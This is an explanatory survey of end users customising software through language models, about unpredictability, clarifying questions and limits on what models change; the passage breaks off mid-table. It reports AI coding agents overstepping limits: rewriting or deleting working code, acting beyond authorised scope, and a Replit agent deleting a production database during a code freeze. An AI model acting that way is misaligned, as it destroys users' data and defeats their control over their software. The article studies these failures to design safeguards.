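# User control over AI-generated changes to software: limiting, checking and undoing what a generative system modifies

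## Software that changes on request, and why the result is hard to predict

Generative customisation means changing an existing interface or workflow by asking a generative model, usually a large language model, to write the change. The person asking is typically an end user, someone who uses software for their own purposes and may not be able to read its code. An end user might ask a mail program for a separate page of newsletters, or a calendar for a column showing travel times. The model turns the request into code, the system installs it, and the software works differently from then on.

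Customising software leaves new code behind, unlike asking a chatbot to do a task once. A chatbot that sorts this morning's mail doesn't change the mail program, but code added to the program to sort mail will also act on tomorrow's mail, perhaps with nobody watching.

### From a typed request to running code

One working example is an email assistant described in *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026), which Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton built and gave to eight people for three days. The user opens a chat panel and types a request, such as a page that tracks job applications, and the model writes a small bundle of files. A manifest describes the feature to the rest of the system. A frontend part runs in the user's browser and displays the buttons or pages. If the feature needs one, a backend part runs on the server and handles data. The bundle plugs into the assistant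 at fixed points and does not change the core program.

The bundle starts as a draft, which the user can refine by talking to the model again. Once the user is satisfied, the system opens a pull request, the usual way for programmers to propose a change to shared code. A pull request normally comes with a diff, which shows how the new version differs from the old one. When someone approves the request, or an automatic rule accepts it, the system redeploys itself with the new code and adds the feature to a registry, where users can switch it on or off. The feature remains after the user logs out, and the version history records it.

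A browser extension runs only in the user's browser, so it cannot change what happens on the server, as Litt, Horowitz and colleagues point out in *Malleable software* (2025), an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch. In some generative interfaces, the model produces the whole screen and regenerates it when the user wants something different.

The kind of change also matters. A change in appearance alters how things look or where they sit, and the user can judge most of it by looking. *Gradual Generation of User Interfaces as a Design Method for Malleable Software* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video homepage on which users could resize sections, adjust spacing and round the corners of the cards. A change in behaviour alters what the software does with data or on the user's behalf, for example by moving emails that need a reply to the top of the inbox. The user can't check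 this just by looking, because a rule that handles today's messages correctly may mishandle a kind of message that first arrives next month. Filters are easy to misjudge because they seem only to tidy the display, but a message they hide may go unanswered.

Some features call a model each time they run. Participants in the email study made one feature that summarised newsletters and another that replied to students' questions. Both need new text for every message, so they presumably work this way. The model writes that text when the feature runs, so the output can vary even if nobody changes the installed code. Testing such a feature on five messages therefore gives less assurance about the sixth than testing a fixed sorting rule on five messages would.

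### Why people seldom tailored their software

Users could change their software long before language models, but Litt and colleagues describe limits to every method. Settings cover only what the developer thought to offer. Plugins work only where the developer has provided for them. Unofficial modifications can take tedious reverse-engineering and are hard to maintain as the underlying program changes. Anyone can edit open-source code, but even changing the colour of a button may require a programmer's tools and some knowledge of the codebase.

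The best early evidence on what kept people from customizing software comes from MIT's Project Athena, a campus-wide computer network. *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991) reports a four-month study of 51 Athena staff, from secretaries to systems programmers. It covered lasting changes that required no coding, such as changes to fonts, menus and key bindings. Even so, 63% cited lack of time as a barrier, while 33% found the software too hard to modify. Those who cited lack of time were often unwilling to risk losing an unknown amount of it. One user expected a typical change to be quick but feared losing working time if it went wrong.

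Mackay's *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software*, an earlier paper on the same staff, reports that 78% had made some customisations but only 11% had worked through their environment systematically, and all of those were current or former programmers. The rest relied on colleagues. More than three-quarters of the participants had received other people's customisation files when they joined. Most groups had one person, whom Mackay called a translator, who adapted files to the needs of less technical co-workers. A language model now does part of the translator's job, but the translator sat nearby and knew what the colleague's work involved.

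Designers tried to lower the skill required to change software. In 1990 Allan MacLean and colleagues at the research centre EuroPARC proposed that each increase in the power to change a program should require only a small increase in skill, an idea that became known as the gentle slope. Spreadsheets come close, since a user can start by editing a number and move on to formulas. But most systems eventually reached the point where somebody had to write real code.

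Litt (2023), in *Malleable software in the age of LLMs*, argued that language models were easing the bottleneck between a rough idea and formal instructions. Litt's earlier system, Wildcard, let people customise websites through a spreadsheet, but users had to write formulas and somebody had to write code to extract the data from each site. A model could now produce both. Litt also warned that a skilled programmer can dismiss a model's bad suggestion, whereas a novice may not notice that anything is wrong.

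Two years later Litt and colleagues defined the wider aim, malleable software, as an ecosystem in which anyone can adapt their tools to their needs with minimal friction. They did not think code generation alone would achieve this. An assistant can do little to change a closed application, and many products that generate software from a prompt build a new, separate application when the user wanted a change to the old one. Mackay's figures suggest that a model helps the third of users who found customising too hard, but helps less with the fear of losing an unknown amount of time, because a surprising result also takes time to find and repair.

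### Three gulfs

Researchers in human–computer interaction have named three of the difficulties that remain. Two come from Donald Norman's 1988 work, summarised in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting something done and knowing which actions will make the system do it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between the system's output and the user's ability to interpret it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) added the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it.

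They argue that older software hid this last problem. Someone who clicks "Bold" has already decided what to do, and the button does only one thing. A prompt box accepts any request, so the user has to work out whether the model can do the task, how to instruct it, and what to expect back. In their view, language models narrow the gulf of execution because users don't have to learn a sequence of commands, but may widen the gulf of evaluation because the output comes from a probabilistic process.

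### An invented example: the treasurer's button

In this invented example, a club treasurer keeps the membership in an app that accepts typed requests for changes. The app lists 200 members: 160 have paid in full, 25 have paid in part and 15 have paid nothing. The treasurer asks for "a button that reminds everyone who hasn't paid", meaning all 40 people who owe money. A button appears, the treasurer presses it, and the app reports success, but only the 15 who have paid nothing get an email. The member list is also in a different order.

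The button is a mis-specified feature, one that fits a possible reading of the request but not what the user meant, because "hasn't paid" can also mean "has paid nothing". The new order of the list is an unrequested change, which alters a part of the software that the request did not concern. The 25 missing emails are a silent failure, a fault in software that runs and looks normal but does not do what the user expects. The success message makes this failure harder to suspect, although it is accurate, because every email the code tried to send went out.

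A scope limit restricts which parts, data or actions a change may touch, either through an instruction to the model or through a rule that the system enforces. Here it could have excluded the member list. If the app keeps snapshots (saved copies of earlier states), the treasurer can perform a rollback, which returns the software or its data to one of those states. That would restore the old order of the list, but it would not recall any emails. An effect that nobody can reverse can only be offset by a further action, called compensation, such as a correcting email to a member who got a reminder by mistake. To reach the other 25 members, the treasurer could try reprompting (asking again in new words) or make a local edit (correcting only the rule that picks the recipients).

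### Where the unpredictability comes from

The treasurer could not easily have foreseen this outcome, because a request leaves decisions open, the same request can produce different code, and a model may rewrite more than the user asked for.

Besides the meaning of "hasn't paid", the treasurer's sentence leaves many other decisions open, such as whether the button should ask for confirmation and what should happen if somebody presses it twice. Running code has to do something in each case. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) uses the term "generation time" for the moment when the model settles every choice that the user left open. Little may remain adjustable afterwards. In the paper's comparison, the video encoder x264, a conventionally written program, offers 184 command-line options. Ten programs that people had made only by describing what they wanted offered 45 between them, and six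 of the ten offered none.

A human contractor would probably ask about some of these points, but models often do not. The website-building agents in *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) tended to treat incomplete instructions as complete and start building. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing requirements on 100 tasks modelled on real freelance commissions. The model GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software for 6% of them from the incomplete request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% with the full requirements. The missing information therefore mattered, and questions recovered only part of it. These were whole projects, each from a job worth at least $4,000, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a single button goes wrong.

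Whether a user notices that a request left something out depends partly on what was missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks with some of the information missing or vague. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. An end user who forgets to say "and leave the list alone" is therefore likely to get a result that looks finished, even if the agent has changed the list.

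*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that when a model answers an ambiguous request the same way several times, the agreement is poor evidence that it has interpreted the request correctly. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The intended answer was the largest whole number, but the model repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind. With ten attempts per task, three models settled on one wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of the short exercises that had been made deliberately vague. The models were not the newest and the vagueness was artificial, so the rates may not apply to newer models or ordinary requests. Still, the treasurer could regenerate the button ten times and each time get one that emails 15 people.

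At other times the code does vary. A language model produces text one token, or fragment, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the resulting differences range from a renamed variable to an entirely different method. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) recorded 50 different programs in 50 runs from Mistral Medium at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the same program every time at that setting.

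Different code can behave the same way. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of a program per experiment, and all of them worked. They differed in details such as variable names and comments, which do not matter to a user who sees only the screen. Differences in design are easier to see. *Vibe to Code* (2026) ran three design prompts three times each and found that the layout generally stayed the same but colours and typography usually changed.

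The quality of the result also varies on open-ended work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of different combinations. A single result, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how good the tool is or how well the next request will go.

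The remaining source of surprise is over-editing, which means rewriting more code than a correct change needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), Zhu, Lim and Kan report a case in which GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines to fix a bug that needed a one-line correction. Over-editing overlaps with unrequested changes but is not the same, because the extra lines may have no effect that a user would ever see. An unrequested change can also come from a single stray line, such as one that re-sorts a member list.

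The risk grows when a user keeps asking for changes, since every revision is another chance to damage earlier work. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) points to research on repeated interface changes in which a central problem was that earlier features were forgotten or overwritten. *Maru* (2026) raises the same concern about interfaces that a model can regenerate almost entirely, because the new version may alter things the user relies on. Users often want to keep the behaviour they are used to. Among the Athena staff, 43% told Mackay that they had customised their software to make it behave as it did before a system change. This tied with automating a repeated task as the most common reason to customise.

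## Saying what the change should be

The treasurer's request went wrong before the model wrote any code. A mis-specified feature often starts when the user has only partly worked out what they want. The user describes part of it and leaves out the rest, because it seems obvious or hasn't come to mind. The model fills the gaps, and the finished feature doesn't show where they were.

A system that receives an incomplete request can ask the user, state an assumption and carry on, or answer as if nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies the behaviour of research agents into these three categories. Answering as if nothing were missing is the worst for an end user, who doesn't learn that there was a choice to make. Better guessing cannot fully solve the problem. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), complete prompts beat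 incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points, and the missing information could not be recovered without the user.

Users leave some things out of their requests because they find them hard to say. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people ready-made generated interfaces and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, including 123 to how a component behaved. They gave several reasons why they would not normally have asked for them. A polished screen looked finished, and once they had seen it they struggled to imagine another. Some knew what they wanted but feared that a prompt would change everything else as well. One feared that the system "would not know where 'here' is".

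### Separate fields and a selected element

A system can get a fuller request by asking for its parts separately. Calò, Sillano and De Russis (2026), in *MorphGUI*, built a form for this into a calendar. The user first chooses whether to change an existing element, add a new one, or change the whole interface. The form then provides two text fields, "What it should do" for function and "How it should appear" for styling and layout. The system combines these texts with details of the selected element, sends them to GPT-4o, and updates the calendar while it is running.

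Eighteen people tried it, half of whom had technology jobs. Each started from the same calendar and tried to make it match a picture of a target calendar, with at most ten attempts per task. The researchers scored how closely the layout, colours, navigation and display of events matched the target.

| Average per participant | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the target | 74.7% | 70.2% |
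| Attempts used | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Minutes taken | 16.7 | 13.6 |
| Words per prompt | 12.7 | 13.3 |

Participants went back to an earlier version more often than they reset the calendar to its original state (2.1 times against 1.1), so they mostly tried to build on what they had. Neither the number of attempts (r = 0.21) nor experience with language models (r = −0.03) correlated significantly with a better result, but with 18 people, only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant. Prompts of 15 to 20 words often gave the best results.

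People often used the wrong field. The average participant put 8.1 styling or layout instructions in the appearance field and 7.7 in the function field, so almost half were misplaced. Participants misplaced function instructions less often, putting an average of 3.5 in the right field and 1.5 in the wrong one. Calò and colleagues suggest that people think of a visual change as an action, as in "transform buttons to circular shape". These errors cast some doubt on the idea that the two fields help users sort out what they mean.

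The paper presents the two-field form as a way to reduce ambiguity, but the study had no single-field version, so it can't show that two fields work better than one. Everyone also did the simple task first. Practice probably helped on the complex task and may have hidden part of its extra difficulty, while tiredness may have made it harder. The target picture is perhaps the larger limitation for end users, because participants could see exactly what the result should look like, whereas someone customising their own calendar may not know yet.

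The form takes little effort to fill in, but knowing what to write was harder. Several participants asked for example requests, and two also wanted the system to highlight the element they were modifying.

Selecting an element saves the user from describing where a change belongs. It works best for changes to appearance, where the user may prefer not to write anything. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) gave 18 people an editor that accepted both prompts and edits by hand, and 14 of them started by hand. They often already knew how to make the edit, and describing it "didn't feel faster". They used prompts mainly for repetitive work or long sequences of edits. A rule about behaviour may have no element on the screen to select, and even if the treasurer selected the reminder button, "hasn't paid" would still have two meanings.

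### Examples, variants and stages

A user who wants a screen to look "modern" may find it easier to point to an example than to describe the look. *UI Remix* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents a design tool that searches about 900 screens from popular mobile apps. The user can apply an example's style to the whole design or only to a selected element, and can circle the part of the example to copy. Twenty-four people without design expertise each made a restaurant menu screen and a news page, using UI Remix for one and, for the other, a version that used the same model, GPT-5, but accepted only text instructions. Wang and colleagues report that UI Remix significantly improved participants' ability to achieve their design goals and encouraged them to explore alternatives.

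Finding and adapting examples takes time, and each revision took about a minute. Browsing many examples can also distract users from their original goal, and relying on a few can make them settle on one style too early. Users in the email-assistant study similarly relied on the features they had seen in a demonstration. The screens in the UI Remix study were static, so the result provides little evidence about whether examples help people specify behaviour.

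The system can also generate several variants and let the user choose. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) cites design research in which people judged ideas more sharply when they could compare them, and designers who saw only one solution tended to fixate on its features. Comparing variants takes effort, and it helps with a mis-specified request only if the variants differ on the point that was mis-specified. Since a model may misread the request the same way every time, the system would have to vary the interpretation on purpose. If the variants were two buttons that email different people, the system would also have to show whom each one emails, because the buttons would look identical.

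Min and colleagues propose spreading the choices over stages. Their video homepage prototype first shows the user's preferred categories, then the layout, then what each section contains, and finally the style. The user can go back to any stage and make a change there. In their second prototype, a team scheduling calendar, the first stage determines whose availability appears. In the third prototype, a course website, students start by choosing which files to show.

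This shows users options that they would have to imagine with a prompt box, but they have to go back through the stages to find them. A designer must also decide in advance what the stages are and what can vary in each, so there may be no stage for a need that nobody foresaw. Min and colleagues have not yet tested the prototypes with users, and it is unclear whether people would bother to go back.

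### Wishes that form on seeing the interface

The methods so far work best for users who have some idea of what they want. Kim and colleagues tested a way to help people discover it. Their prototype, Ditto, generates an interface and then looks for decisions the request left open, such as the order of a list or an assumed weekly budget. It marks some of these on the screen for the user to respond to, in ways such as offering alternatives, showing a question, leaving a slot empty, or tinting a value that the user can correct. Ditto can also show questions or a rough sketch before it produces the finished screen.

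Twelve people used Ditto to make three interfaces each, for learning, writing and planning. They saw 330 marks and acted on 139 of them (42%). They also rated 169 preferences, and said that 63% of these had not been on their minds until they saw the mark. They still typed 54 prompts of their own, and the researchers found eleven further wishes that participants never expressed to the system. One person wanted to merge some tabs but was "too lazy to edit that".

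The marks take up attention, and some participants found the conspicuous ones annoying. Participants acted on 50% of the marks that interrupted them and 37% of the quieter ones. Repeating a mark that someone had passed over did not help much, as the response rate fell from 24% at the first showing to 13–15% after that. Showing more marks did not reliably increase engagement, and one participant asked for "better questions, not more questions". But participants rated the marks they ignored as almost exactly as welcome as those they used, in some cases because seeing an alternative confirmed that they preferred what they had.

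How much participants welcomed the questions seemed to depend more on the person than on the task, although the differences were not statistically significant. Three participants then used Ditto for their own tasks over three to four days. Some of their preferences about how Ditto should ask questions settled quickly, and all three wanted a single profile they could adjust for particular tasks.

Kim and colleagues did not include an interface without marks for comparison, so their studies can't show how much the marks added. They also did not measure whether the resulting interfaces worked better. Eight of the twelve participants had some formal education in design or frontend development, which many end users lack. A mark can also create a preference the user would have been fine without.

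### Sliders and menus in place of words

It is hard to say precisely in words how much of a quality you want. A user who asks for "shorter" may get something far too short and then have to ask for "a bit longer". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a technique called malleable prompting in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*. It turns phrases in a prompt into controls. In a request for a blog post, for example, "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter. An optional table gets an on/off switch, and a choice such as the intended audience gets a menu.

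Menus and counters simply replace words in the prompt. Sliders work on the model's probabilities for the next token. For each possible token, the system compares the probability with and without the phrase, and multiplies the difference by the slider's value, λ:

log p(adjusted) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

The phrase has no effect at λ = 0 and its ordinary effect at λ = 1. At λ = 3, the slider's maximum, the difference the phrase makes is tripled.

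Twelve people tried to reproduce target texts with these controls and with ordinary prompting, in counterbalanced order and using the same model for both. Each target had four required qualities, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. The texts met an average of 3.61 of the four with the controls and 3.31 with prompting alone, a modest gain, but participants felt much more in control (6.25 against 4.08 on a seven-point scale). Eight of them still preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls can be more work than it is worth. One participant had to try a slider's maximum before the values in between meant anything. The study covered emails, explanations and other writing, so it is only indirect evidence about changes to software.

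*Spatula* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to animations, which are small programs. It searches the code for adjustable properties and attaches sliders and drag handles to the animated elements. When the user has finished, it writes the chosen values back into the program. Six people tested an early version, and some overlooked existing controls or wanted additional ones. One discovered only at the end that dragging would change a circle's radius. The final version added hints and a way to request more controls. Twelve people rated it highly for controllability and enjoyment, but they used four interfaces in a fixed order with Spatula last, so practice may explain part of its advantage.

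A generated control also limits the user to the dimensions the system has picked out. *AlignUI* (2026) found that the controls GPT-4o chose for image editing often differed from those users preferred. A slider for the minimum debt that triggers a reminder could help the treasurer, but only if the system had already identified the amount owed as what mattered.

### Questions before the code

A direct question can settle a meaning that no slider or sample screen would reveal, but choosing which questions to ask is difficult. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps only questions whose answers would change what the program does. It first drafts many questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards any that don't concern the required behaviour or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same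 test inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it, which reduces the influence of a bug in any one program. *CONTRA* keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

Fang and colleagues tested this with four models on 419 incomplete programming tasks, allowing up to five questions per task. When the models decided for themselves what to ask, they raised on average 19% of the questions the benchmark lists as necessary. CONTRA raised 38%, and a larger share of its questions were necessary. The final programs improved much less. The share that passed the tests rose from 62.5% to 64.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 56.1% to 57.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Questions made a much bigger difference in SWE-Clar, probably because its whole-project requests left out far more.

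Each question takes some of the user's time, and some users won't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to favour questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In the study, performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

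End users can't count on being asked to clarify an incomplete instruction. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions for managing computer systems, 1.7% of runs with DeepSeek-v4 included a clarifying question, compared with up to 44.5% with Claude Haiku. The rate also varied with the coding tool that ran the model. With Codex-5.1-mini, it was 31.8% in one tool and 10.5% in another, possibly because only the first gave the model an explicit way to question the user.

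A system that doesn't ask questions can still state its assumptions. The spreadsheet agent PISTA, for example, shows them in a list of requirements that the user can edit. This avoids a delay but only works if the user reads the statement, and coding agents seldom give a full one. Fang and colleagues examined the decisions that the agent Claude Code reported after a change. Only 2.9% of the reported decisions covered what the request had left open, what the agent did about it, and what it could have done instead. An add-on based on CONTRA raised this to 46.3%.

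### One question for the treasurer

Suppose the club's app had used this method on "a button that reminds everyone who hasn't paid". A question about whether fully paid members should get a reminder would drop out, because the request already answers it. A question about the button's colour would drop out because it has no bearing on who gets an email. "Does a part payment count as having paid?" would stay, because the two answers produce different mailings:

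| Members | Number | Part payment counts as paid | Part payment does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nothing | 15 | Reminder | Reminder |
| Paid in part | 25 | No reminder | Reminder |
| Paid in full | 160 | No reminder | No reminder |
| **Emails sent** | | **15** | **40** |

The two versions treat 175 of the 200 members identically, so the test inputs must include a member who has paid in part. If every test member had paid everything or nothing, both versions would send the same emails and the app would wrongly discard the question. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a test can find no difference even when one exists.

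The wording of the question also matters. The treasurer might be puzzled by a question about "partial payment states", but could answer "Should I remind only the 15 members who have paid nothing, or all 40 who still owe money?" in seconds, without knowing any code. The app has to run both rules on the real member list before it can ask this. The answer would have prevented the 25 missing emails, but not the re-sorting of the member list, because hardly anyone would think to ask whether a reminder button should change the list's order.

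## Limiting what the system may alter

A scope limit could have protected the order of the member list, depending on how strict it was. A stated limit, such as the instruction "don't change anything else", works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is built into the surrounding system, which blocks a change or an action whatever the model writes. Users may not be able to tell which kind they have. For example, someone who circles a button before typing a request can't see whether the system will replace only that button or just tell the model where the user pointed.

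The main ways to limit what the system may alter are, from weakest to strongest, instructing it to leave the rest of the software alone, selecting a region for it to change, requiring all changes to pass through a structured description, confining changes to a separate module that attaches at fixed points, and setting permissions that the model cannot override. Stronger limits generally also rule out more of the changes a user might ask for.

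### Asking the model to leave the rest alone

The easiest way to limit what a system changes is to add a sentence to the request. To test how much this helps, Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python problems with correct solutions and put one or two small errors into each solution, such as a "less than" sign in place of "less than or equal to". Reversing those errors is the smallest fix, so the researchers knew how much each repair needed to change. In half of the tasks, the smallest fix changed a single token, which here means a name, number, operator or punctuation mark.

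Their main measure is excess edit distance. The edit distance between two versions is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Zhu and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens in the longer version, which makes long and short functions comparable. They then subtract the distance of the smallest fix:

excess = distance(faulty version, model's version) − distance(faulty version, smallest fix)

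Suppose a function has 50 tokens and one of them is wrong. An edit that replaces 11 tokens has a distance of 11/50 = 0.22. The smallest fix has a distance of 1/50 = 0.02, so the excess is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. An edit that replaces only the faulty token has an excess of zero.

Across the 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting tested, working repairs had a mean excess of 0.195 when the request ended "Fix and complete my function", equivalent to about ten unneeded token changes in a 50-token function. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" cut the excess to 0.131, or about seven such changes, and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, so the instruction is well worth adding, but two-thirds of the excess remained.

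Stricter wording lowered the excess further in a smaller test with one model, Qwen3-14B. The ordinary preservation request lowered it from 0.123 to 0.074, asking for the smallest possible patch lowered it to 0.035, and setting a budget of three changed lines lowered it to 0.024. With the budget, 79.3% of repairs passed, slightly fewer than the 80.3% with the ordinary request. A line budget suits a small bug, but an end user who wants a new feature cannot know how many lines it needs.

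Some models over-edit far more than others. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to fix a bug that only required correcting one boundary. The added code checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and the long one passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same bug to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that fixed it every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, and the newest models did not always insert the fewest.

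Some additions also change what the program does. Among 530 working repairs with an especially high excess, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests did not catch. One function was supposed to write measurements to a file line by line, but GPT-5.5's repair collected them and wrote a single list, which could break another program that reads the file line by line. The 35% is approximate because a model assigned the labels, and when five models labelled a sample independently, they agreed least about this category.

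Developers can also train a model to preserve code, so that the user doesn't have to ask. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared faulty programs with their corrected versions and gave extra weight during training to the tokens the two versions shared, which penalised the model more for failing to copy them. In one test bug, a loop stopped altogether when it should have skipped a single item. The correct fix replaces `break` with `continue`. The original model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. After ordinary training it fixed the bug but added a needless check, and after PAFT training it changed only that one word.

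On two collections of Java bugs, models trained with PAFT fixed up to 65.6% more bugs at the first attempt than models given ordinary training, and their edits were up to 32.6% smaller on average. The models were small and still failed on most realistic bugs, with one fixing 10.1%. PAFT also changed the order of the training examples and trained the model on the prompts as well as the answers, so the extra weight may not explain the whole gain. This kind of training changes what a model tends to do but does not enforce any limit on its edits.

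### From short functions to whole applications

The functions in the over-editing study averaged about ten lines, and the smallest fix for each changed at most two. They had no user interface, and no other files depended on them. The study therefore can't show whether a model will re-sort a member list while adding a button elsewhere, or whether asking it to preserve existing code would prevent this. The study also tested only repairs. A new feature has no known smallest version to measure against, and code that looks excessive may be part of what the user wanted. Edit distance also counts every token equally, although changing one token could make a program delete the wrong records.

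Evidence from larger projects comes mostly from coding agents, models that can open files and run commands on their own. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects with an outdated instruction file. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code, none of them rewrote it. One sentence can therefore work at this scale too, but the agent had rewritten the code because it was following instructions, so other text the model reads can weaken a request to leave code alone.

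Telling an agent what it may touch seems to work better than leaving it to guess. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as tidying a folder that held two junk files and the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user had authorised, but it did in 17.1% of the matched cases without that passage. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a similar statement to 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete old files, for example limiting deletion to files that belonged to a certain person and a certain component. Three agents ran each request, and none of the 384 runs attempted anything outside the stated scope.

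Even if the runs were independent, zero failures in 384 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%. That rate may be acceptable for a misplaced button but not for a deleted database. The researchers also knew which actions were out of scope, while users often don't think to state those limits. In the original runs, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

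A system can also violate a limit that somebody has stated. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held its live data, during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software (SFist, 2025).

### Selecting a region

Pointing at part of the screen saves the user from listing everything that should stay the same. Image tools offered this before most software did. *BlendScape* (Rajaram, Numan and colleagues, 2024) generates a shared backdrop for a video call from the participants' own surroundings. A mask marks the parts of each person's background that the model must keep, and a slider sets how much the mask covers. The user can also circle part of the scene and type what should appear or disappear there. Another slider sets how strongly the prompt influences the result, and a history lets the user return to earlier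 scenes.

Fifteen people made over 300 scenes with BlendScape in one-hour sessions. They liked how little effort it took to make a scene, but controlling the details was harder. For example, one participant wanted presentation slides and got a playground slide. Although a single edit took about 20 seconds, removing distracting elements could take several rounds. Some participants said they would rather prepare a scene before a work meeting than risk a surprise during it.

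This evidence is early and comes from old image models, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The participants all worked for the company that built BlendScape, mostly in design and product jobs, and the study did not compare it with another tool. But as the playground slide illustrates, limiting a change to a region does not limit what the change means, and this problem also applies to software.

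A mask protects software less well than it protects an image. An image editor can leave the pixels outside a region unchanged. In software, the code behind a button can change data shown on another page, such as a member list, even if the user circles only the button. Participants in the BlendScape study spotted flaws more easily when the picture included their own rooms. Users may likewise notice damage to a screen they know well, but not to a hidden rule.

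To keep changes within a chosen region of a program, the system has to limit which code the model can edit. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* on tasks from 115 real code repositories. They compared written rules with special editing tools, including one that can alter only the body of a single function. They used two agent programs, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average rate of 11 kinds of misbehaviour, such as altering unrelated files, creating unrequested ones or failing the task.

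| Limits on the agent | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Special tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Rules and tools selected for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The written rules made almost no difference on average, while the special tools helped both agents. But with all five tools available at once, the agents sometimes chose the wrong one, and smolagents failed 52.6% of its tasks, up from 32.1%. The best results came when a second model picked a few rules and tools to suit each task. Because that version combined rules and tools, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

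OpenHands improved less, partly because it kept its ordinary file editor and command line and could still make unrequested changes with them. Adding a restricted tool enforces a limit only if the unrestricted tools are also removed. Without the added limits, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash altered existing files in 30% of the runs where it was asked only to run or test a function. Do and colleagues attribute this to a file tool that combined reading and writing, so the agent could write even when the task required only reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer unrequested changes.

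### A description between the model and the screen

A system can also stop the model from writing program code. Instead, the model fills in a structured description of the interface, and a fixed program turns it into what the user sees. Google's *Introducing A2UI* presents a system in which the agent sends this description as data. The app displays only components from its catalogue of approved ones, such as cards, buttons and text fields. Google gives security as a reason, since running whatever code a model writes can be dangerous.

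The app enforces this limit, so an agent can't make it display a component that the catalogue lacks. The limit also rules out anything the description cannot express. If the catalogue has no map, a developer has to add one before any wording of the request can produce it.

*momenTUM* (2026) describes a platform for research that questions people repeatedly during their daily lives. A model can draft a study in the format that researchers edit by hand. The system checks the draft's structure and returns the details of any error to the model for another attempt. The researcher can then edit the draft before using it. The check covers only structure, so a well-formed study with the wrong question can still pass. A check of this kind would also pass a reminder rule that selects people who have paid nothing.

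*Maru* uses a shared description to keep successive versions of a generated interface consistent. The description contains rules for how items are grouped, nested and ordered, and for what the user's own terms mean. Someone looking for a flat might group the listings by neighbourhood, put commuting distance ahead of price, and define "affordable" as under $1,800 a month. The user can state a rule in the chat, edit it in a panel, or create it by rearranging the interface. For example, dragging a flat into a new column changes the grouping rule.

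When the user asks for something new, a model first selects the rules that seem relevant. The grouping and nesting rules guide the choice of layout, such as a table or a timeline, and the model then fills in the layout using all four kinds of rule. A list can become a timeline while the neighbourhood groups and the meaning of "affordable" stay the same.

Twelve people used Maru and a similar system without the rules for tasks such as planning a picnic. The comparison system received the same history of the user's actions, but as a plain log. Participants judged whether each interface met their needs:

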